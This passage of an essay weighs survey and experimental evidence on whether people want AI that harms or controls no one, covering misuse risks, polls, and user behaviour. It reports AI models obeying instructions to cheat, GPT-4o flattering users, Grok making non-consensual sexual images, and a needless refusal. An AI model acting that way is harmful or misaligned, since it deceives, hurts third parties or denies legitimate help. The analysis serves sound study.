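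People who want to do harm may seek out access, and experts sometimes turn malicious after they have it. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 US anthrax attacks and whom a licensing scheme would probably have approved. Still, a small group is easier to check than a billion people. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to certain laboratories more closely could make a real difference in the first years of a dangerous technology, while few people know how to use it.

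A company can instead let everyone use its AI and block only the most dangerous requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that would help someone make biological weapons. Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to save money, since classifiers aren't required. And a company that publishes a model's parameters can't make anyone who downloads them run a classifier.

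Limits on physical materials would still work if someone got past the limits on AI. Bostrom would prefer that a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, so that people can't buy their own machines for making it. The monitoring would have to improve a great deal. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

### The people who keep access

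Limits on access to AI leave some people with abilities that everyone else lacks. If only 10,000 people could use the most powerful AI, the rest of humanity would have to trust them, and a few of them might use it to stage a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues support restricting the most dangerous models, but they also warn that letting only a trusted minority control AI could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

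Amodei, whose company would probably keep access to AI if it were restricted, says he is likely more worried about people seizing power with AI than about terrorism. He explains that the greatest danger of a power seizure comes from the strongest actors, because anyone seizing power has to overcome everybody else. Weak actors can cause destruction if it is easier to cause than to prevent, and they far outnumber strong ones. Taking AI away from weak actors therefore reduces the risk of destruction but may increase the risk that a strong actor seizes power.

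Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends on the size of each risk. Suppose that limiting access creates a 2% chance each year that the people who still have it will seize power, and that this would be as bad as a terrorist catastrophe. Limiting access is then clearly right if wide access carries a 63% risk of such a catastrophe, but it makes people less safe if that risk is 1%. Two people who want exactly the same things from AI could still take opposite sides because they disagree about q.

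States could watch everyone who has access instead of limiting who gets it. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings live and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output, at about $140 per person a year. He doesn't recommend building it, and he accepts that it could help a despotic government crush its opponents. But he thinks something close to it may be necessary if mass destruction ever becomes easy, and that there might be no time to build it after the danger becomes obvious.

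According to the convergence claim, people want AI that neither harms nor controls them, but the panopticon would protect them from harm by using AI to control them. Many people would presumably accept this to save their cities, but they would be giving up freedom from control to get protection from harm.

Narrower limits require less sacrifice. An AI that refuses to help anybody make a plague gives its owner little power over other people, as long as the owner can't secretly switch the refusal off. Some vaccine researchers would need exceptions, and somebody would have to decide who gets them. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that using it requires permission from several independent groups, and these exceptions could require the same.

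### What the majority's good will can do

The good will of the majority does reduce the risk. If one person in a thousand wanted mass harm instead of one in a million, a 1% yearly risk would become a near certainty. Agreement also makes laws easier to pass. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

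But a law that nearly everyone supports still has to stop the few who don't. Even if reading (b) of the convergence claim, that people do not want AI to harm or control anyone, were true of 99.9999% of people, they could still face a 63% chance of catastrophe every year. Such wide agreement would therefore give them very little reason to feel safe.

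## What the public says in surveys

Polls can show what most people want, but they are too small to pick out the one person in a million who might want mass harm. American pollsters asked about AI often in 2026, especially after AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Very large majorities of respondents want safe AI. It is much less clear whether they mind AI harming other people, or what they would give up to prevent it.

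### Fear of AI and support for rules

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of US adults released on 30 September, found that 91% thought it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this.

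The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel based on random sampling. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control but disagreed about the pace of development.

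Both polls support reading (a), that people do not want AI to harm or control them, but they are weak evidence for reading (b), that people do not want AI to harm or control anyone. A selfish person has reason to want guardrails, because they also restrict other people's AI. And "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so a general who wants drones that obey only him could sincerely call it extremely important.

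The 86% may be only weak evidence for (c), that people will make sacrifices for safety. The question mentioned slower AI development as a downside, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for many of them a slower pace would be a benefit.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people to choose between two fears, and more were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", and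 their most common fear was job loss (64%).

The fear of misuse counts slightly against the convergence claim, since people who have it evidently don't expect everyone else to hold (b). But they could be right to worry even if nearly everyone did hold it, because a few malicious users might be enough to cause harm. So the 52% figure doesn't show how common malice is. Some of the 52% may also have been thinking of governments or AI companies rather than terrorists. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

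A few questions were about control in people's own lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll in the same series, found that 80% of 1,397 adults surveyed in March would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about six in ten of 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025 wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These are clear results for (a), but someone who would hate to have an AI boss might, as a manager, be willing to let AI set other people's schedules.

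### Safety or staying ahead of China

CBS News also found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended two days later, seems to have found the opposite. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the US, and 23% thought staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

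The two results probably differ because the pollsters asked different kinds of question, not because Americans changed their minds over a weekend. Other polls show the same pattern. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, asked people whether they agreed with a statement about not being overtaken by China. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters had to choose between caution and speed.

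| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Whether the US must develop AI faster than China | Most said yes |
| TechNet | Whether they agreed with a statement about avoiding being overtaken by China | 62% agreed, 15% disagreed |
| Pew Research Center | How important it is for the US to lead the world in AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
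| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world is more important | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Fox News | Whether they favour careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

People answering any of the first three questions could want the US to win and also want AI to be safe, and many do want both. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and at least 79% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents favoured maintaining rules for AI safety and data security. The two shares add up to at least 158%, so at least 58% of respondents must have given both answers.

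The Reuters/Ipsos and Fox questions made people choose, so they show which aim more people put first, but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who would let China get a month ahead gives the same answer as someone who would let it get ten years ahead. The pollsters also made caution easy to choose, since hardly anyone is against developing AI "safely and responsibly". If they had asked people to choose between slower and faster American progress, without describing either as safe, the result might have been much closer.

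The results of a single survey question can be reported in very different ways. In Pew Research Center's survey, 43% of people think it extremely or very important to lead. Including those who think it somewhat important raises the figure to 77%, almost the same as Gallup's 79%.

The AP-NORC poll offers a fairer comparison because the same people rated several aims on the same scale without having to choose between them. Fortune reports that about eight in ten considered human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This fits the Reuters/Ipsos result well.

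The CBS result shows that most Americans value staying ahead of China, and the Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that most would put safety first if they had to choose. Together, these results give some support to (c), because people chose safety over something that many of them also want. They are not evidence about (b), because respondents may have been thinking only of their own safety, and none of the questions mentioned what American AI might do to people in China.

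### What people would give up for safety

Americans agree less about more drastic measures. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development down and 13% said it would be bad, with the rest unsure or not answering. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

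Politico polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September about pausing AI development. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% thought development should pause to reduce the risks, 31% thought it should continue and 22% didn't know. Of all respondents, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not back a pause.

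Some of this 15% may resemble Grace's Bob, who buys the AI system although he suspects where it will lead. Others may think a pause wouldn't work, or that China would ignore it. People who oppose a pause for one of these reasons might be willing to give up a great deal for a measure they thought would succeed.

People also seem to prefer measures that burden someone else. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% put making AI companies legally liable for harm in their top three, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Only 27% chose slowing AI development down. A slowdown would burden the public too, by delaying benefits such as cures for diseases, which 48% of the same respondents named among their top three hopes for AI. Respondents may instead have thought liability more effective. But support for liability is weak evidence for (c), because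 most respondents would not be liable themselves.

AI may not matter enough to many people to change how they vote. In September a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues. The organisation presumably wanted a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. A voter who tells a pollster that AI safety is very important may still vote based on candidates' views on prices or healthcare.

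People are more strongly opposed when pollsters describe an AI they expect humans to lose control of. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, which defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. 58% of voters opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This further supports (a) and the view that people agree more about misalignment than about misuse. It doesn't show what the 58% would give up, because many of them may not want anything superintelligence could offer.

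A better test of (c) would specify what people would have to give up. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept cancer treatments arriving two years later, or pay $20 a month more for an AI system that had passed independent tests. The answers would still be only stated preferences, but people would know what they were agreeing to.

### AI that kills or watches other people

Questions about weapons come closest to testing (b), because the people a weapon harms are almost never the ones answering the poll. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Adults born in 1997 or later opposed it by 69% to 24%, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%.

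More than a third of adults, then, accept AI that helps to kill people. Some of them may still support (b) because they believe AI picks targets more accurately and so spares civilians. Some of the 51% may not hold (b), since they may accept killing the same people with weapons that humans aim. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was likewise mainly that current AI is too unreliable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for rules on AI, had Morning Consult survey 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). When asked whether AI weapons should ever be able to kill someone in war without a human making the final decision, 57% said no and 29% said yes.

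The 29% figure for people who would let AI weapons decide alone is probably too high. In the same poll, only 13% opposed requiring a human operator to approve the use of lethal force, so more than half of the 29% did not oppose a rule that would prevent what they had supported. Some may have misread the question, which called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Others may not have had a settled opinion. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February that included a middle option. In that poll, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% favoured deployment.

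Opinion also seems to depend on how concretely people picture the weapons. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April. When asked what they thought about AI in war, most of those with a clear view opposed it. In the next question, they were told that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours, at a pace impossible without AI. This time, support was the most common view.

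People became more favourable when the harm was real and the victims were foreigners, which seems to count against (b). But Slingshot introduced the two questions differently. The first began with the story of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which may have encouraged opposition. The second began with the military's own account of how useful AI had been. It left out civilian deaths, including the bombing of a girls' school, which some respondents who still objected mentioned.

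Surveillance polls have a similar problem. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 24% of respondents would let the government use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 62% would not. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in the same month about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes", they split 45% to 44%. People may accept surveillance more readily when they imagine somebody else being watched. If so, the first result belongs to (a) and the second counts against (b). But "security purposes" also sounds more reasonable than continuous tracking, and the questions differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

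A pollster could separate these explanations fairly easily by asking a random half of the sample about AI tracking people in their own town, and asking the other half the same question about people in a foreign city. Any large gap between the two halves would come from who was being tracked.

The public seems to want some limits on how AI may harm or control others, which is the weaker version of (b). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters in March, found more support than opposition for letting AI companies limit military use of their technology. In ITIF's poll, just 29% said companies must give the military full access. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, 41% wanted it to negotiate limits or safeguards,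 12% wanted it to require the company to allow these uses, 16% wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the US, and 31% weren't sure.

None of these polls asked people whether they themselves would use AI to hurt someone. Few would admit it to a pollster, so psychologists' surveys of cruelty and vengefulness are a more promising source of evidence.

### Outside the United States

Americans' views on AI are a poor guide to what people think worldwide. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The US stood out for combining high nervousness with low trust. People with higher incomes were the least nervous overall, but at every income level, more than a third of people were concerned that AI would replace their job within five years.

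American polls therefore probably overstate how worried the rest of the world is. People elsewhere may still care just as much about safety. Someone may feel relaxed about AI because she trusts her government to regulate it, and she might be furious if it didn't. Excitement and nervousness are also feelings about what AI will do to people themselves and their country, so they are at most evidence about (a). A Brazilian who is excited about AI and a German who is nervous about it could agree on whether it should help an army choose targets.

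### What people ask for unprompted

Pollsters choose the subjects they ask about, which can make a concern seem more important than it is. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high gave their main reason in their own words. Of these, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, which is about one in ten of all adults, while 27% worried about AI eroding human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. When AP-NORC asked about human control directly, eight in ten said it was extremely or very important. People may well consider control important even though most of them don't think of it first.

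In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied open answers in much more detail. They used PRISM, a dataset released in 2024 with responses from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. It includes samples that match the census in Britain and the US, but has very few people from the Global South. Each participant imagined instructing an AI model how to behave, and wrote two to five sentences about the traits it should always have and the behaviour they didn't want to see. The average answer was 40 words.

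One researcher then read every answer and marked which of about fifty values it mentioned. She scored each mentioned value 1 if the person wanted it, −1 if they wanted the opposite and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them as a check.

They measured agreement between coders with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the coders agree on a share *p* of the answers, and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

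κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two coders agree on 90% of answers but would have agreed on 80% by chance, because most answers don't mention the value, κ is 0.5. The two human coders scored 0.49, which is moderate agreement, so the percentages below are approximate.

Truthfulness was the most popular value. It was requested by 49% of people, and no other value reached 25%. About 21% asked for what the researchers classed as safety, meaning that AI should keep people free from danger or threat. Some wanted AI to warn users before showing them disturbing material or to avoid encouraging self-harm. Others wanted it to protect third parties, and one wrote "Don't help terrorists". Five people mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots from harming humans, and one mentioned Skynet,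 the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

This 21% is the most direct evidence here on how people want AI to treat others, but the category combines (a) and (b). It includes people who want warnings about violent content, which protect users, and people who don't want AI to help terrorists, which protects potential victims. In both cases, the people protected may include the respondent. The researchers didn't count the two groups separately.

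The other 79% did not mention safety, but they did not reject it either. People with room for only two to five sentences often leave out what they take for granted. None of the 1,500 participants asked for the opposite of safety, which is encouraging, although anyone hoping to misuse AI would have had good reason not to tell a researcher.

People disagreed about the rules meant to make AI safe. About 11% mentioned these guardrails. Of these people, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Some opponents called them censorship, or wanted the truth even if it hurts. Others had run into guardrails that blocked something harmless. One person wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the AI refused to play the parent. An AI that refuses too little may help someone hurt others, but this refusal protected no one and denied the user help they wanted.

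Eighteen percent of people also didn't want AI to push opinions or show bias, and fewer than 1% wanted it to. Many wanted to make their own decisions. These answers are the study's best evidence about control, and they support (a) because they describe how an AI should treat its user. But people disagreed about what counts as bias. Some complained about a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others about a "white male eurocentric" one, so an AI that seemed neutral to the first group might seem manipulative to the second.

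Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that AI companies rely on an illusion of consensus. Companies often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and averaging those choices can hide a minority's wishes. The evidence of disagreement is good on guardrails and on how human an AI should seem, where people openly contradict one another. It is weaker on safety, because a person who asks for safety and another who asks for politeness may each want both.

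The researchers also looked at 50 conversations in which PRISM participants could choose between answers from AI models. Twelve of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. The numbers are tiny and the users may not have noticed the errors, but people did not always pick answers that reflected the value they most often said they wanted.

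## What users choose in practice

How people use AI is a harder test of the convergence claim than what they tell pollsters. The strongest evidence against reading (b), that people do not want AI to harm or control anyone, comes from cases where a user knowingly harmed a third party and could easily have avoided it.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported the results, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

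Some of the 597 Americans in the first experiment reported the die rolls themselves. The others had a simple computer program report them, and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for which number it should report for each face of the die. Some chose its training data, which could be all honest reports, a set with some inflated reports, or all sixes. The rest set its goal on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

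| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, by writing rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing its training data | about 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those outside the self-reporting group could choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and they cheated about as much as the people who had no choice.

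To cheat by writing rules, people have to write down the lie, for example that the program should report a six when the die shows a one. If they set a goal instead, they only have to turn a dial towards profit, and the program works out which numbers to change. Köbis and colleagues argue that people often stay honest because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or have others see them that way. A vague goal lets them profit from cheating without asking for it. But honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write the lie down, which the researchers hadn't expected, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Having a program tell the lie also seems to make cheating easier.

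The same thing could happen in business. A landlord who would never phone his rivals to agree on rents might buy software advertised as a way to raise rents, and might prefer not to ask how it works. Köbis and colleagues mention one such program, whose maker the US government sued over alleged price fixing.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Anyone who set the dial even one position away from "maximize accuracy" counted as dishonest, and some participants may have taken the researchers' "maximize profit" option as permission. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half cheated as much as the dial allowed. The main results also held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they measured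 how inflated the reports were instead of how many people cheated. Vaguer instructions therefore seem to increase cheating, although the exact share of people who cheat is uncertain.

### Obeying a dishonest instruction

People now mostly instruct AI in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent, either of which might report the rolls for them. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the figure for written rules, probably because people who write instructions usually have to say what they want. There was no clear evidence that people asked AI to cheat more than they asked humans to.

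The human and AI agents differed much more than the instructions did. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and offered the people a bonus for doing what the writer intended. When a writer wanted as much cheating as possible, the people obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a later test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such instructions, and Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. This difference between people and AI is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about coups.

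The researchers also tried adding warnings. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's instruction saying that the model was not permitted to misreport the rolls, but no dishonest user would add that. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still usually cheated when the same sentence was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. These models are now old and current ones may refuse more often, so the findings about people will probably hold for longer than the findings about AI.

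### From cheating to harm

A participant who lied about the die cost the researchers at most 25 cents. Cheating in this task predicts some real misconduct, such as dodging fares and deceiving customers, but the task has no obvious victim.

Köbis and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which cheating hurt a charity. The 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for declaring their earnings. The Red Cross, which most of them strongly supported, received 35% of whatever they declared. Of the 1,390 instructions, 78% asked for an honest declaration, 12% for a partial one and 10% for declaring nothing.

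When a writer wanted to declare no income, the AI obeyed 61% of the time and human agents 26%. This gap overstates the human agents' honesty, because human and AI agents were equally likely (35%) to declare all the income anyway, according to more detailed results from Köbis and colleagues. The human agents often compromised by declaring part of the income, which the AI rarely did.

A participant who hid a dollar gained 35 cents, and the Red Cross lost the same amount. Hiding the money is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values the Red Cross's money even slightly less than his own. Such a person could still care a great deal about others, so hiding the money doesn't show that he would let AI injure somebody for money. The more surprising result is that most participants didn't cheat, even though nobody would have punished them.

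On average, participants wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. Even this small difference would matter a great deal to a tax authority if millions of people had AI fill in their returns.

These participants generally knew that they were cheating, and being honest would have cost them a few cents. In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. However, 74% of the people who wrote instructions, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

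Using a machine can also make people more cooperative, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found in a game where members of a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Selfish players in that game risk hurting themselves, whereas in the tax experiment only the Red Cross lost money.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

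People may also approve of a rule for everyone and still want an exception for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans about a self-driving car that must either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In their first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger.

In another survey, respondents imagined being in the car with a relative and rated how likely they would be to buy each type on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues also had people divide 100 points among several ways of programming cars. The car that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

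Respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring every self-driving car to minimise deaths, even though it would mean that nobody had to accept the risk while other people avoided it. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, the law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

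Here the buyer knows that a third party would be harmed, and an alternative would kill fewer people. But the buyer doesn't want to hurt anyone, and the alternative could kill him or his child. Accepting that risk is about the largest sacrifice for other people's safety that reading (c) could require. Someone who refuses to make it might still give up quite a lot to protect a stranger.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the surveys encouraged people to think only as passengers. Car buyers are also pedestrians around other people's cars, and might choose differently if reminded of this.

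Later surveys give mixed results. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, questioned 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives and 46% would choose such a car for themselves, a fairly small gap. In Japan there was almost no gap, with 55% wanting all cars to save pedestrians and 57% choosing that car for themselves. When the Japanese respondents chose between cars at different prices, their choices implied that they would pay about £4,000 more for a car that saved pedestrians than for one that saved the most lives.

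But respondents' choices shifted when they thought about their families. After they imagined a young relative who would often be a passenger, the share choosing a car that protected its occupants rose from 23% to 57% in Britain and from 16% to 40% in Japan. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, more of them chose the car that saved pedestrians. They seem to have cared more about saving their relatives than about saving themselves.

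Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 people in China who said they would pay more for a car that saved its occupants. By contrast, in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put people in simulated driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. The gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found therefore seems real, but it depends heavily on the question and the country. Nobody in these studies bought a car or risked their life, so even the answers about buying are only stated preferences.

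### When AI refuses

Chatbot users choose between AI systems that refuse some requests and AI systems that don't. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Pasch (2025) studied nearly 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%.

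Users give up nothing when they vote, so Kireyev looked at whether people kept using a chatbot after it refused a request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from another user. Kireyev compared such conversations to estimate how much the refusal itself put people off. Thirteen combinations of a model and a group of conversations had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of those, some users apparently stayed only to try the refused request again.

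This weakens the commercial argument for safety, because a safer product costs more to provide when customers leave over its refusals, and the people those refusals protect may not be customers.

People can dislike refusals without wanting to hurt anyone, because AI also refuses harmless requests, such as the PRISM participant's wish to rehearse coming out to a parent. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tried to separate the two by giving 480 participants either a harmless or a malicious motive for the same question. For example, one participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, while another might want to turn them into something offensive. Both groups liked full answers best, and motive made almost no difference to their ratings.

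This is less alarming than it sounds, because the participants were playing a part and had no real victim in mind. They also disliked flat refusals more than twice as much as vague answers that gave general information but no usable details. Some of their annoyance was therefore probably about being turned away, and a company can reduce that without helping anyone do harm.

Users may also prefer answers that are bad for them. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied when an AI made up an answer than when it refused to answer, although they minded refusals less when the AI explained them. A made-up answer mainly harms the person who relies on it. Because that person may not know the answer is false, these ratings are poor evidence that people want false information, but a company that trained its AI on them could end up with an AI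 that makes up answers.

### The flattery of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it began to flatter users excessively. The writer Jasmine Sun describes on jasmi.news how users tested it with increasingly ridiculous prompts. Its replies stayed cheerful even when users said they had stopped taking their medication and believed they were Jesus. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

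Sun attributes this to OpenAI being a product company as well as a research lab. Such companies test changes on users and keep those that improve measures like the number of "thumbs up" clicks. People enjoy praise and reward it, although few would ask for a dishonest assistant. Sun describes this as a conflict between first- and second-order preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. A chatbot that learns only from users' first-order preferences will keep flattering them, even if they wish they didn't want flattery.

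This complicates even reading (a), that people do not want AI to harm or control them. Flattery mainly harms the user, and people can want something that harms them without wanting the harm. Many users also couldn't have known they were being flattered, because someone who is told his business plan is brilliant doesn't see everyone else getting the same praise. Once the flattery became obvious, users complained and OpenAI responded, as the commercial argument predicts, but a model that flattered more subtly might have stayed in use.

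In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. So many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend they had lost, that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Choosing GPT-4o is better evidence of what these customers wanted than a click, because they had a less flattering alternative and were willing to pay for the old model. But they may have valued its warmth or writing style and put up with the flattery. The people who missed the model in August also may not be the ones who mocked its flattery in April.

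They were also a small minority by the end. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates how popular the model would have been if it had been free for everyone, but it doesn't suggest that most people strongly wanted to keep it.

### Sexual images of real people

The demand for fake sexual images of real people is much stronger evidence against (b). Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly, where the women and people they knew could see them. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million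 sexualised images in eleven days, though some of these presumably showed no real person or were made with the subject's consent.

The users could see that the women in the photographs were dressed and hadn't asked for the edits. They could easily have found pornography made by consenting adults, or used AI to make images of people who don't exist. Unlike these alternatives, Grok gave them images of a particular woman who hadn't agreed. Some users wanted to humiliate her and others probably thought it was a joke, but either way they wanted something that harmed her, or at least didn't care that it did.

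If each user responsible had made 30 of the images, there would have been 100,000 such users, or one in 5,000 on a network of 500 million people. This is only an illustration, because a few people may have made thousands of images each. But it shows how abuse can be far too common to blame on a few fanatics even when the great majority of users take no part in it.

X first limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, regulators in several countries had become involved. The women in the edited images were not necessarily Grok's customers, so they depended on public anger and the law for protection.

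### How much use is harmful

Most ordinary chatbot use is much more innocent. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that an automatic moderation program flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. In *EvalTree* (2025), such a program flagged 4.7% of instructions as toxic, and 19.5% in a group of tasks about communicating on sensitive subjects. The program seems to miss many toxic requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

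However, a toxic request isn't necessarily an attempt to harm anyone. The program analyzes only the text, so it can't detect what the user plans to do with it. It might flag a novelist's murder scene but miss a polite request for a letter to trick a pensioner out of her savings. Chatbot Arena also attracts people who enjoy testing what AI will do. The share of users who want to hurt somebody could therefore be well below 3%, though these figures don't rule out a higher share.

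A small share can still mean many requests. Kireyev puts the number of AI chatbot conversations at hundreds of millions a day. If there were 300 million, and one in a thousand was an attempt to harm someone, there would be 300,000 attempts every day. Most would presumably be petty, such as a cruel message to a former partner. Attempts at mass harm could be thousands of times rarer, too rare to show up in percentages like these.

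### Switching to a safer product

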